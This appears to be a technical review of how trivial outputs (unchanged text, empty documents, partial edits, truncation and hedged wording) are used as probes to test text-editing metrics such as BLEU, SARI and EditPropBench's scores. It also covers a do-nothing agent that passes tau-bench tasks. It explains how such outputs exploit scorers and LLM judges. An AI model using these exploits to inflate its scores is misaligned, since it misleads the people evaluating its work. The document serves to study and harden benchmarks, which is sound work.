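# Trivial baselines as tests of text-editing metrics: unchanged, empty, partial, truncated and hedged outputs

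## Text-editing benchmarks, their metrics and the idea of a probe

A text-editing benchmark is a standard test of how well a computer system revises text. The system receives a text and an instruction, such as "fix grammar errors" or "make this simpler", and returns a revised version. A metric is a rule for scoring that revision as a number. Researchers rank systems by these scores and sometimes train systems to raise them, so a faulty metric can place a system that changes almost nothing above one that makes the requested edits.

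A quick way to check a metric is to score an output whose quality nobody would dispute. If the instruction asks for a correction and the output is the unchanged original text, it deserves no credit. If it gets a high score anyway, the metric is at fault. Researchers call such simple outputs trivial baselines. A trivial baseline used to test a metric is a probe, and a way to get a higher score than the output's quality deserves is an exploit.

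### What a benchmark contains

*EditEval* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) puts several older editing datasets into one format, which is fairly typical of editing benchmarks. Each item has an identifier, the input text, the "gold" edits that a good system should produce, a task type and, for updating tasks, outside documents containing the new information. The task type determines the instruction, and there are seven types, including simplification, making a text more neutral and correcting grammar. Since a sentence usually has several good revisions, some datasets supply more than one reference. JFLEG, a grammar dataset, has four corrected versions of each sentence, and ASSET has ten simplified versions. The metric compares the output with each reference and keeps the best score.

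References work less well when the text is long and good revisions can differ in wording almost everywhere. Some benchmarks therefore supply labels that mark which parts must change and which must stay. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, which has 170 tasks on spreadsheets, slides and documents. For each task, a program checks a list of required changes and a list of things the system was not allowed to change. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) introduces RevPropBench, a related benchmark in which the user asks for one local change to a structured data file and the system must find the other entries that depend on that change.

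### Why copying scores well

Editing metrics are open to exploits mainly because a good edit leaves most of the text unchanged. The clearest example is BLEU, the oldest metric in wide use, which came from machine translation. It measures what share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, normally for n from 1 to 4) also occur in a reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues say BLEU suits small edits badly because an unchanged word is nearly always right in editing, whereas in translation it is nearly always a mistake.

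Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) show in *Excision Score* that BLEU can approach a perfect score when an edit fails completely. Suppose the original is a long passage X followed by a short ending Y, and the instruction is to change Y to Z, so the reference is XZ. The system instead returns XW, where W is wrong. As X grows and the endings stay the same length, nearly all the n-grams of XW lie inside X and match the reference. The two texts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU tends to 1.

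This can happen even when the texts are not very long. If a system should change one word in the middle of a 200-word text but changes it to the wrong word, 199 of the output's 200 words still match the reference. The error affects two of the 199 word pairs, three of the 198 three-word sequences and four of the 197 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four shares that match, which is about 0.987. A system that leaves the word unchanged gets the same score, so BLEU does not distinguish between the two failures, and it scores both close to the 1.0 of a perfect edit.

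The same argument applies to other scores that compare only the output with the reference, including ROUGE, an overlap measure from summarisation research. Gruzinov and colleagues cite a finding from FRUIT, a benchmark for updating Wikipedia articles, that copying the source unchanged scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE.

SARI, a metric that researchers designed for text simplification, brings the original text into the comparison. It looks separately at the n-grams the system added, kept and deleted, and checks each group against what the references added, kept and deleted:

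SARI = ⅓ (F_add + F_keep + P_del)

Here F is the F1 score, which balances precision (how much of what the system did was right) against recall (how much of what was needed the system did), and P_del is the precision of the deletions. An unchanged text adds and deletes nothing, so it can score only on the middle term. That term approaches 1 as the shared text grows, so a system that changes nothing can get up to one third of the maximum score, which is much better than BLEU's 0.987 but still not zero.

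In one set of EditEval results, whether the best model beat the unchanged input depended on the metric. The task was to correct grammar in text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and news. On SARI, the copied input scored 32.3, while the best model, an 11-billion-parameter system called PEER trained on Wikipedia's edit histories, averaged 52.1. On GLEU, the same outputs scored 86.0 for the copied input and 85.2 for PEER. GLEU is a variant of BLEU designed to correct BLEU's tendency to reward unchanged text. It penalises n-grams that the reference changed and the output did not, yet copying still scored higher than every model's average.

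Gruzinov and colleagues have evidence that when a metric gives unchanged text a high score, its scores track the quality of edits less closely. They took 984 short programs, each with a bug whose correct repair changes about 5% of the code, and had nine language models produce three repairs of each. They then tested every repair and measured how well various metrics correlated with passing. When they placed 2,000 to 3,000 random characters in front of the original, the reference and the output alike, BLEU's correlation fell from about 0.51 to about 0.45 and SARI's from 0.572 to 0.549, although the repairs themselves were the same. Rescaling the scores linearly to cover the full range from 0 to 1 would not help, because it leaves correlations unchanged. They propose deleting the text that all three versions share and computing SARI on the rest, which reduces the score for unchanged text to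 zero. The evidence comes from code, not prose, and on a second set, where the reference edits changed about 21% of the program, the metrics did not differ significantly. The problem is worst when the edit is small, as it usually is when revising a document.

When a benchmark supplies labels, the simplest metric is string matching. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes whole-string matching, which compares the entire response with the right answer, from substring matching, which checks whether the response contains the right answer. Both methods take little compute and give repeatable results, but they miss correct answers phrased in unexpected words. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output, can accept an unlisted paraphrase, but it also makes its own errors. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026)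 found that a judge in their database-migration tests changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers.

### EditPropBench: one changed number and its consequences

Kruthof (2026) built *EditPropBench*, a benchmark that uses both a matcher and a judge, and tested its metrics with a set of probes before interpreting any system's score. The task is to change one fact in a scientific manuscript and then repair every other sentence that the change made untrue.

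Scoring this requires knowing which sentences depend on which facts, and real papers do not come with that information, so Kruthof generates the manuscripts. A program starts from a fact graph, a diagram that links each fact to the facts that follow from it and to the sentences that depend on them, and writes a stiff template text. A language model then rewrites each sentence in more natural prose, and automatic checks confirm that the required values are still there. An edit instruction names one fact, its old value and its new value. The main corpus has 122 such items, built on 89 manuscripts.

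Each sentence is scored as a unit and has one of three labels. A direct-target unit states the edited fact explicitly and must take the new value. A required-update unit depends on the fact and must also change. A protected unit is unrelated to the fact and should stay the same.

In one item the manuscript describes an invented benchmark of 215 documents, and the instruction changes 215 to 80. In the fact graph the document count implies another fact, the description of the corpus as medium-scale, and this must now become small-scale. The consequences run through the text:

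| Label | Wording in the manuscript | What the edit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Direct target | The sentence that names the count of 215 | 80 in place of 215 |
| Required update, number mention | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 80 in place of 215 |
| Required update, literal qualifier | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | "small-scale", or words to that effect |
| Required update, free-form | "a benchmark neither tiny nor sprawling" | A description that suits a small corpus |
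| Required update, free-form | "a setup spanning a few hundred items" | A description that suits 80 items |
| Protected | Any sentence that does not depend on the count | No change |

The fourth type of required update, the implicit update, uses a paraphrase from a small fixed set, such as "of intermediate scope". Kruthof groups the implicit and free-form units into a hard stratum because rules that swap one string for another cannot solve them. For example, a search for "215" will not find "neither tiny nor sprawling". Of the 1,907 required updates in the corpus, 1,239 are easy number mentions and only 442 are implicit or free-form. The grouping matters because a system could do very well on the whole set while missing most of what the benchmark is about.

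Three metrics follow from the labels. Local Edit Success (LES) is the share of direct-target units that the system updated correctly. Edit-Ripple Adherence (ERA), the headline figure, is the same share for required-update units. Collateral Damage Rate (CDR) is the share of protected units that the revision damaged, so lower is better. An output that replaces 215 with 80 wherever the figure occurs and copies everything else has an LES of 1 and a CDR of 0. It makes one of the four required updates in the table, so its ERA is 0.25 on those four and 0 on the two in the hard stratum. Among the five language models that Kruthof asked to edit the manuscripts directly, ERA on the hard stratum ranged from 0.148 to 0.705.

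Kruthof also reports a global consistency score (GCS), without giving a formula for it, and combines it with LES in a coherence-conditioned gap:

CCG = max(0, LES − GCS) · σ((LES − 0.7) / 0.05)

The first factor is the amount by which local success exceeds global consistency. A large gap means that the system made the requested edit but left the rest of the manuscript inconsistent with it. The second factor is a gate based on the logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is 0.12 when LES is 0.6, 0.5 when it is 0.7 and 0.88 when it is 0.8. With LES at 1 and GCS at 0.4, CCG is almost 0.6. With LES at 0.6 and GCS at 0, the gap is also 0.6, but the gate reduces CCG to about 0.07.

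Kruthof describes the gate as a safeguard against systems that look coherent only because they avoid editing. This seems right only if LES is read alongside CCG. A system that changes nothing has an LES of 0 and therefore a CCG of 0, but a system that carries every consequence through perfectly also has a CCG of 0. A low CCG is therefore a good sign only if the output made the direct edit.

A two-stage scorer checks whether a required update is correct. Stage A, a string matcher, credits a sentence if it contains the new value, or an alias registered in the benchmark, and omits the old value. It makes an exception for legitimate references to the old value as part of a revision, which presumably covers phrases like "reduced from 215". The condition on the old value is useful because it rejects sentences that mention both values without indicating which is current.

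Stage A is strict about wording. If a system rewrites "neither tiny nor sprawling" as "compact by design", a careful reader would accept the change, but the matcher marks it wrong unless someone has registered that phrase. In Stage B, the scorer takes each unit that Stage A found incorrect or missing and asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three separate calls, whether the revised sentence asserts the new value in any wording. The same model judges whether a protected unit has been damaged.

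On required updates, the judge receives only the sentences that the matcher has rejected, so it can add credit but never remove it. An exploit therefore has to work on only one of the two stages. If the matcher rejects a bad sentence, the judge could still credit it, because the judge may respond to vague or cautious wording in a way that a string search would not.

### What makes an output a probe

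Kruthof calls the set of tests a falsification gate. It consists of simple outputs, and the scores of real systems count only if none of these outputs earns undeserved credit. An output is suitable for the gate if it meets four conditions.

A probe applies a fixed, deterministic rule to the input, so anyone can reproduce its output, and a surprising score cannot be due to a clever model or a lucky sample.

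The score a probe deserves is known in advance from the rule that builds it. An unchanged manuscript deserves an ERA of 0, but an output that correctly makes half of the required updates deserves about one half, and only a higher score would point to a fault. The deserved score can also differ between metrics on the same benchmark. Wu and Wu made 50 test files with the requested change done correctly and one unrelated change added. Their strict pass-or-fail check correctly rejected all 50. Their partial score, which gives 10 points out of 100 for leaving other content alone, averaged 90. Whether 90 is too high depends on what one thinks a partial score is for, and the designer has to decide that before running the test.

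A probe targets one suspected exploit, because a high score is harder to interpret when the output combines several. If an output drops half of the text, hedges the rest and scores well, the designer learns that something is wrong with the metric but not what to repair.

The designer also states a bound beforehand, which is the highest score, or the largest advantage over another output, that still counts as a pass. This is done beforehand because a person who sees the score first can nearly always find a reason to accept it. EditPropBench's hedging probes, for instance, have a bound of +0.05.

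Several other kinds of output resemble probes but serve a different purpose. A comparison baseline is a simple system that a better one should beat, and its score is a finding about the task. EditPropBench has two, a find-and-replace program and one that uses a table of synonyms. On a version of the corpus that counts easy and hard units together, both reach an ERA of 0.75, compared with 0.773 to 0.904 for the language models. The programs actually updated those sentences, so their score shows how much of the task requires no understanding of the text and is not a sign of an exploit.

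A floor is the score from which a scale effectively starts. On the hard tasks of OfficeEditBench, the partial score is 0.8 S + 0.2 P, where S stands for the required changes and P for the preserved content, each out of 100. (Eight of the 50 tasks also give some weight to asking the user a question.) An unchanged file has S = 0 and P = 100, so it scores 20. The best of the three products that Wu and Wu tested averaged 51.29, about 31 points above that floor. A floor is harmless when everyone knows about it, but makes weak systems look competent when nobody has measured it. Running the unchanged input as a probe measures the floor.

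A positive control is an output known to be good, which a sound metric must score highly. Positive controls are needed because a useless metric that gave zero to everything would still pass every probe whose deserved score is zero. Wu and Wu ran reference solutions for this reason, and their checks accepted all 50 on the hard tasks. They caution that the references and the checks may share the same assumptions, so a legitimate solution in another form could still fail.

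The last concept related to a probe is an output optimised against the metric. A search or training process produces it by trying many variants and keeping whatever scores best. This process can find exploits that nobody has thought of, whereas a designer has to suspect an exploit before building a probe for it. Designers should still run probes first because they take less work. Grynets and colleagues, for example, run a null-agent check, which scores an agent that does nothing, before they let any process optimise prompts against a metric.

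The probes for text editing fall into five families, each of which EditPropBench includes in some form:

| Probe | Output | Exploit it tests for | Version in EditPropBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity probe | The input text, unchanged | Credit for text that was already there | Identity |
| Null probe | An empty document | Credit for containing no errors, when there is no text to contain them | Null |
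| Partial-edit probe | A fixed part of the required changes, with the rest copied | Credit for the whole task after doing only part of it, or only the easy part | Half-Identity, Three-Quarter-Identity, Edit-Direct-Target-Only |
| Truncation probe | Part of the text, with the rest dropped | A better score from deleting the sentences that are hard to update | Truncation-Abuse |
| Hedge probe | The text with cautious or vague clauses added and no real change made | Credit for wording that a matcher or a judge mistakes for an update | Hedge-Bot, in several variants |

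## Doing nothing: the unchanged text and the empty document

The two simplest probes are the unchanged text (the identity probe) and the empty document (the null probe), neither of which takes any editing to produce. They test for opposite faults, since a metric can overrate the identity probe for what it preserves and the null probe for having no errors. The null probe is also the simplest output that ignores the input, although a fixed text chosen by search can score much higher.

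Some items need no change, so the identity probe should not always score zero. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) uses a test set of 1,312 sentences from essays by learners of English, of which 136 need no correction. If the metric is the share of sentences that end up correct, the identity probe should score 136/1,312, or about 10%, and only a higher score would point to a fault.

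### Copying compared with human editing

BLEU's tendency to give copied text high scores is easiest to see in text simplification, where researchers have scored unchanged sentences alongside human simplifications. *MUSS* (2020), which presents a system for simplifying sentences in several languages, reports both scores on validation data from ASSET, TurkCorpus and Newsela. ASSET has ten human simplifications of each sentence, and TurkCorpus has eight. Newsela consists of news articles that professionals rewrote, with one simplification per sentence.

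| Dataset | Output | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | Unchanged sentence | 94.44 | 22.53 |
| ASSET | Human simplification | 72.67 | 45.22 |
| TurkCorpus | Unchanged sentence | 99.27 | 26.96 |
| TurkCorpus | Human simplification | 77.21 | 40.66 |
| Newsela | Unchanged sentence | 20.69 | 12.00 |

On ASSET, the unchanged text scores almost 22 points higher than the human simplifications on BLEU and almost 23 points lower on SARI. The comparison slightly disadvantages the human simplifications, because each was scored against only the other nine, with one duplicated to keep the number of references at ten, while the unchanged text was scored against all ten. One missing reference is unlikely to explain the BLEU gap.

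The copy wins because an n-gram counts as a match in BLEU if it occurs in any of the references. A copied phrase fails to match only if every editor changed it. If each of ten editors independently has a 20% chance of leaving a phrase alone, the chance that all ten change it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the copied phrase matches 89% of the time. A human editor's new wording matches only if one of the others happened to choose the same words. With a single reference, the copied phrase would match only 20% of the time, so adding references, the usual remedy for an unfair metric, makes copying look better on BLEU.

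The low score on Newsela fits this explanation, but the professionals also rewrote much more heavily, cutting the average sentence from about 23 words to 14 in the training data. Even on Newsela, copying may not score much lower in BLEU than a good system. The MUSS version with the best SARI on Newsela had a BLEU of 18.61, though on a separate test set.

A metric that compares meanings instead of words can also give the unchanged text a high score. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and then matches each word with the most similar one in the reference. A simplified sentence is supposed to mean nearly the same as the original, so the original is also close in meaning to the reference.

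In *LENS*, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on 60 long sentences from recent Wikipedia articles. Each sentence had two human simplifications. One, chosen at random, served as the reference and the other as the human output. They compared the human output with four trivial ones: a copy of the input, a copy with 10% of the words dropped, one with 5% of the words scrambled, and one with a full stop inserted in the middle. BERTScore ranked some of the copied or corrupted outputs above the human ones. SARI correctly ranked the copy below the human output, but it ranked the corrupted sentences above the intact copy, presumably because it counts any corruption as an edit and some of the deletions match the reference's.

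Maddela and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs of 24 systems on 100 older sentences, giving each output an overall score from 0 to 100. The unchanged sentences averaged 76.8, about ten points below the best human simplifications but higher than 10 of the 18 automatic systems, including ACCESS, which averaged 73.3. On the full test set from which the 100 sentences came, *MUSS* reports a SARI of 40.13 for ACCESS and 20.73 for the unchanged text. SARI therefore scores ACCESS almost twice as high as the unchanged text, which the raters slightly preferred.

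The raters may have been right, since a copy is grammatical and keeps the meaning, and many early systems damaged both. An unchanged text deserves no credit for editing, but it should still rank above a text that the editor has made worse. Maddela and colleagues trained their metric, LENS, on 12,000 such ratings, and it ranked the human output first, the copy second and the corrupted outputs last. On pairs of outputs from the newer sentences, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.331, which is still weak but clearly better than 0.149 for SARI and 0.112 for BERTScore.

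### How incomplete references reward caution

Metrics for grammatical error correction often compare edits instead of whole texts. The standard one, F₀.₅, combines the precision and recall of a system's edits and gives more weight to precision. An unchanged text contains no edits, so its recall and score are both 0, and this baseline reveals no flaw in the metric.

Choshen and Abend show that such a metric can still reward systems for changing very little. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 short sentences and estimated from the answers that people would produce an average of about 1,351 different corrections per sentence, most of them very rare. Annotators accepted even the rarest corrections 78% of the time, so a benchmark with two references per sentence misses most good answers. They estimate that a perfect system that corrects sentences the way people do would get an F₀.₅ of only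 0.42 against two references, which is lower than the scores of two real systems.

They explain the incentive with a simple model. Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong and has to decide whether to change it. Let p_detect be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, p_correct the probability that the system finds a valid correction, and p_coverage the probability that the references contain a given valid correction. Leaving the phrase alone earns credit with probability 1 − p_detect, and changing it earns credit with probability p_correct · p_coverage. So the system does better by leaving it alone when

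p_correct · p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

For example, let p_detect be 0.8, p_correct 0.6 and p_coverage 0.3. Changing the phrase earns credit with probability 0.18 and leaving it earns credit with probability 0.20, so to maximise its score the system should leave a phrase that is 80% likely to be wrong. With complete references, p_coverage would be 1, the probability of credit for changing the phrase would rise to 0.6, and the system should make the correction. A metric that penalises wrong edits more than missed ones, as F₀.₅ does, strengthens the incentive to leave phrases unchanged.

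Choshen and Abend also found that the systems of the time changed far less text than human correctors did. This agrees with the model but does not prove that the metric was the cause, because a system may also leave errors alone when it fails to detect them. Adding references helps only slowly. Even with 20 per sentence, a perfect system would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

The identity probe cannot detect this bias because exploiting it requires a few safe edits, and the unchanged text contains none. A positive control can detect it by testing whether a human correction that is not among the references scores as well as it should. The human rows in the ASSET and TurkCorpus results serve this purpose, and their BLEU scores show a problem that the copy's score alone would only suggest.

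### Giving no change a fixed score

Some designers deal with copying by building the score of an unchanged text into the metric, most simply by measuring improvement over the original. The Scribendi Score, a metric for grammatical error correction that needs no references, gives 0 to an unchanged sentence, a positive score to one it rates as better and a negative score to one it rates as worse. Harmful edits can therefore score lower than no edits, which the simplification ratings suggest a metric should allow.

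The post-editing task at WMT (2025), a yearly conference on machine translation, applies the same idea to the correction of machine translations. A system receives a source sentence, a translation and notes on the translation's errors, and must improve it with as few changes as possible. The main score uses COMET, a metric that a language model computes after training on human ratings of translations:

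ΔCOMET = COMET(source, corrected translation) − COMET(source, original translation)

The organisers include a "No-op" baseline, which leaves every translation unchanged. The two terms are then identical, so ΔCOMET is 0. A system with a negative ΔCOMET scored lower than this baseline, and readers can see this without knowing the original's COMET score.

The zero follows from subtraction, so it would hold even if COMET were a very poor metric. Subtraction removes the credit for unchanged text but does not correct COMET's other errors once the text changes. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that automatic translation metrics remain susceptible to fluent text unrelated to the source. An empty translation has no guaranteed score, so the designer has to run the null probe to find out what score COMET gives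 it.

WMT also reports a gain-to-edit ratio, which measures how much improvement a system gets for the amount it changes:

Gain-to-edit ratio = quality improvement / TER(original translation, corrected translation)

Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text. For the do-nothing baseline, the improvement and the edit rate are both 0, so their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. WMT's task description includes no rule for this case.

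Defining the ratio as 0 for unchanged translations would also affect the scores of real systems, because a good post-editor leaves correct translations alone. Suppose a system edits one translation in 100 and has a ratio of 0.5 on that one. Its average is 0.5 if the unchanged translations are left out and 0.005 if they count as 0. Dividing total improvement by total editing avoids the problem for every system except the do-nothing baseline.

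The ratio is also unstable when there are very few edits. In a 50-word translation, changing one word gives an edit rate of 0.02. The ratio is then 1 if the change raises the quality score by 0.02, and −1 if it lowers the score by the same amount. An editor that does almost nothing can therefore have nearly any ratio. This is a good reason to treat ΔCOMET as the primary measure and the ratio as a supplement on editing efficiency, as Lavie and colleagues do.

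Gruzinov and colleagues' Excision Score applies SARI after deleting the longest sequence of words or symbols that occurs in the same order in the original, the reference and the output. Suppose the original says a corpus has 215 documents and the reference says 80. If the output is unchanged, the deletion leaves "215" in the original, "80" in the reference and "215" in the output. The output has added nothing, deleted nothing and kept a word that the reference dropped, so it scores 0. This score also depends on a convention, because the precision of deletions is 0/0 when there are none and has to be counted as 0.

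Removing the shared text can put two distant edits next to each other and form an n-gram that nobody wrote, so Gruzinov and colleagues ignore any n-gram that runs across separate changed regions. Finding the exact longest common sequence of three texts takes time proportional to the cube of their length, so they combine two-text comparisons, which reduces this to the square. On their program repairs, the version that compares individual code symbols had a correlation of 0.643 with passing the tests, compared with 0.599 for a version that compares whole lines and 0.572 for SARI. The size of the units compared therefore matters when the edits are small.

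Excision Score can rank a wrong edit above the unchanged copy, which scores 0. If the output changes 215 to 90 instead of 80, it gets some credit because both the output and the reference deleted 215. Gruzinov and colleagues intend this, reasoning that two editors who remove the same text partly agree. This ranking is debatable for factual corrections, since a reader may find a new wrong number at least as harmful as the old one.

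The empty document scores low on this metric, but not necessarily zero. It shares no text with the source or the reference, so the metric removes nothing before scoring and counts every source word as deleted. If the reference deleted 5% of the words, 5% of the output's deletions are correct, which gives a score of about 0.05/3, or 0.017, on single words.

### Both probes on an EditPropBench item

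EditPropBench needs no reference text, so neither probe can score by resembling one. On the item in which the corpus shrinks from 215 documents to 80, the two probes deserve the following scores:

| Output | LES | ERA | CDR | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged manuscript | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty document | 0 | 0 | 1, if a missing sentence counts as damaged | 0 |
| Complete and correct revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, if GCS is 1 |

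The unchanged manuscript still has 215 in the direct target, so LES is 0. The four passages that needed updates still describe a corpus of 215, so ERA is 0. Every protected sentence is intact, so CDR is 0, its best possible value. Like CCG, CDR therefore gives the same score to an editor that does nothing and one that does everything right.

The CCG of 0 does not depend on how consistent the manuscript is. With LES at 0,

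CCG = max(0, 0 − GCS) · σ((0 − 0.7)/0.05) = 0 · σ(−14) = 0

whatever the value of GCS, provided that it is not negative. Kruthof sets a bound of 0.05 on the CCG of the identity probe and reports a pass on all three of the corpora tested, but the probe could hardly have failed. Even with GCS at 0, CCG exceeds 0.05 only when LES is above about 0.58. The test would therefore raise an alarm only if the scorer credited more than half of the direct targets although nobody had touched them. It can catch a badly broken program, but it says almost nothing about whether CCG is a good metric.

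The arithmetic also gives little support to Kruthof's view that CCG's gate guards against systems that avoid editing. The gate has no effect on an unchanged text, whose first factor is already 0, and it makes a weak editor's result look better. Suppose a system makes half of the direct edits and leaves a completely inconsistent manuscript, with LES at 0.5 and GCS at 0. The gap is 0.5, but the gate is only 0.018, so CCG falls to 0.009. By comparison, CCG is almost 0.6 when LES is 1 and GCS is 0.4. Ranking editors on CCG alone would therefore put the one that did nothing first, the weak one second and the most useful one last.

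The identity probe's bound on CDR is more informative, because a language model judges whether protected sentences are damaged, and it can wrongly flag an unchanged sentence. It did so on one of the 122 items, after which Kruthof relaxed the bound. The unchanged manuscripts' mean CDR over all items was 0.007.

The main question is whether the judge ever credits an untouched sentence as a required update. "A benchmark neither tiny nor sprawling" contains no number, and a lenient judge might decide that it describes 80 documents well enough. Kruthof's list of bounds does not include one for the identity probe's ERA. Some indirect evidence suggests that the judge gets this right. In one of Kruthof's examples of failed edits, the corpus grew from 90 documents to 195 while a sentence still described the data as "a focused handful of items", and the judge labelled that sentence stale. The find-and-replace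 program, which leaves implicit and free-form sentences unchanged, also has an ERA of 0 on the hard stratum. A direct bound on the identity probe's ERA would still be better, and it would be easy to add.

The null probe tests the matcher's requirement that the new value be present. A simpler scorer that checked only for stale values would give an empty document a perfect score, because it contains none. EditPropBench's matcher also checks for the new value, doesn't find it, and passes the missing sentences to the judge.

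The judge is less reliable here, because language models sometimes accept an empty answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply as correct on questions whose reference answer was "N/A". Kruthof requires the null probe's LES to be exactly 0, and the probe met this requirement on all three corpora.

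That bound may not be enough for the next version of the benchmark. The hard stratum includes 19 sentences that the right revision would remove. The current scorer gives no credit for removing them, so the best language model got none for 17 correct removals. Kruthof plans to credit such absences, which would raise that model's ERA from 0.705 to about 0.74. But an empty document also lacks all 19 sentences. If absence alone earned credit, the null probe would get 19 of the 461 hard units, an ERA of about 0.04. Its LES would stay at 0, and the existing test would still report a pass. The new rule will need a bound on the null probe's ERA or a requirement that the surrounding text survive.

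### An agent that does nothing

The same exploit exists outside editing, wherever the correct result of a task is to change nothing. τ-bench tests AI agents (language models that can call tools) on customer service for an airline and a shop. The scorer compares the company's final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

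An agent that returns immediately without doing anything therefore passes all such tasks that require no particular text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* measured its success rate, along with that of an agent that prints out all the data it can access:

| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

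The second agent also leaves the database unchanged, but its output contains the required text for a few more tasks, which account for the extra 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. Both agents are deterministic, so repeated runs give the same results.

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, three percentage points less than the agent that did nothing. Both figures are for the airline tasks, and scores on the retail tasks or on a revised task set would not be comparable. The GPT-4o agent may still have had useful ability, since it may have completed many solvable tasks and lost points by making changes that the rules forbade. The overall percentage hides this, but separate scores for solvable and forbidden requests would show it, because the do-nothing agent would score 0 on any task that requires a change.

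Here, unlike in EditPropBench, the probe's final state is correct, but there is no evidence that the agent looked up the booking, applied the rule or told the customer. A scorer could require some of these steps before giving credit for a refusal.

A later recount suggests that the problem is small on the retail tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026) ran an empty record of actions through τ-bench's official scoring function, and it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%). The earlier 6.0% corresponds to about seven tasks. Changes to the task files or a different way of running the agent could explain the difference. Both figures are low compared with the average scores of 0.40 to 0.73 that three language models reached on 15 of the retail tasks. The recount did not cover the airline tasks, where doing nothing scores much higher.

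Zhang and colleagues also ran a null probe on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. They submitted an empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log of the work. The benchmark's original scorer gave this submission 0.648 out of 1 because it checked the submission's form but did not compare the records with the correct ones. A scorer that makes that comparison gives the empty file 0.

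## Partial edits: doing only the easy part

A partial-edit probe makes some of the required changes, so it deserves some credit. The test is whether the metric gives it more credit than those changes deserve.

EditPropBench has three of these probes. Half-Identity and Three-Quarter-Identity rewrite only some of the required-update units. Kruthof does not give the exact rule, but the names suggest that the first leaves half of those units unchanged and the second leaves three quarters. Edit-Direct-Target-Only changes the sentences that state the edited fact and copies everything else.

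### What a half-finished edit deserves

An EditPropBench item has between 10 and 21 required updates, with a median of 16. On an item with 16, Half-Identity should get an ERA of 0.5 if it corrects 8, and Three-Quarter-Identity should get 0.25 if it corrects 4.

Suppose Half-Identity scored 0.6 instead. The eight corrected sentences account for 0.5, so the other 0.1 must be credit for sentences that nobody touched. That is 1.6 of the eight, a false-credit rate of 20%. In general, if the probe makes a share r of the updates and the scorer accepts all of them, the false-credit rate is

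(ERA − r) / (1 − r)

The assumption that the scorer accepts every real correction matters, because errors can cancel in the total. A scorer that misses 10% of the real corrections and wrongly credits 10% of the untouched sentences would still give Half-Identity exactly 0.5. Checking the verdicts on corrected and untouched sentences separately is therefore safer than looking only at the total.

The identity probe also measures false credit on all 16 sentences. A partial edit is still a useful test when a judge reads the whole document, because after seeing several correct values the judge may assume the rest are correct too. EditPropBench probably has less of this problem because its judge grades one sentence at a time.

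It also matters which updates the probe makes. A typical item has about ten number mentions, two literal qualifiers and four units in the hard stratum, and there are several ways to correct eight of them:

| Updates made | ERA on all 16 units | ERA on the hard stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Eight number mentions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half of each type | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four hard units and four number mentions | 0.5 | 1 |

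All three outputs should score 0.5 overall, because ERA counts every unit equally. A weak editor is much more likely to produce the output in the top row. A good partial-edit probe should therefore make only the easy edits, and the designer should check that it scores 0 on the hard stratum as well as 0.5 overall.

Kruthof limits Half-Identity's CCG, not its ERA, to 0.05. The probe met this limit on all three corpora, as it had to if it made no more than half of the direct edits, because LES is then at most 0.5 and CCG cannot exceed 0.009.

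### What substitution alone earns

Kruthof's two comparison programs, Find-Replace and Synonym-Table, also do only the easy part, so they score 0 on the hard stratum by construction.

For a fairer comparison, Kruthof made a stress-test corpus and counted the easy units in its scores too. A language model reworded each implicit sentence separately, so nobody could list the phrases in a table beforehand. Both programs reach an ERA of 0.75 on this corpus.

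That is close to the share of easy units. In the main corpus, number mentions make up 65% of the required updates and literal qualifiers another 12%. If the stress-test corpus has a similar mix, a program that replaced only numbers would score about 0.65. Find-Replace apparently also replaces the standard labels, such as "medium-scale" with "small-scale". Adding synonyms doesn't improve the score, since the two programs' scores are the same to four decimal places.

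Edit-Direct-Target-Only scores 0.041, although it also works by substitution. Kruthof describes it as editing exactly the units that explicitly mention the edited value. Taken literally, that description would include the number mentions, and the score would be at least 0.65. The probe most likely edits only the sentences labelled as direct targets, which ERA does not count, while Find-Replace goes through the whole manuscript. If the corpus shrinks from 215 documents to 80, the probe would correct the sentence that states the corpus size but leave "across 215 paper-like documents" unchanged elsewhere.

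The direct edit alone has an ERA of only 0.041, while Find-Replace, which makes the same kind of swap in more places, scores 0.750. Kruthof interprets this gap as the difference between a local substitution and carrying an edit through the text. But Find-Replace does not work out any consequences of the edit either, so on this corpus an editor can reach an ERA of 0.75 just by replacing literal text throughout.

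If the probe edits only direct targets, its ERA should be 0. Kruthof does not explain the remaining 0.041, which amounts to about two sentences for every three manuscripts. The substitution may have reached a few required updates, or the judge may have credited unchanged sentences. Scoring the probe with the matcher alone would help distinguish these explanations.

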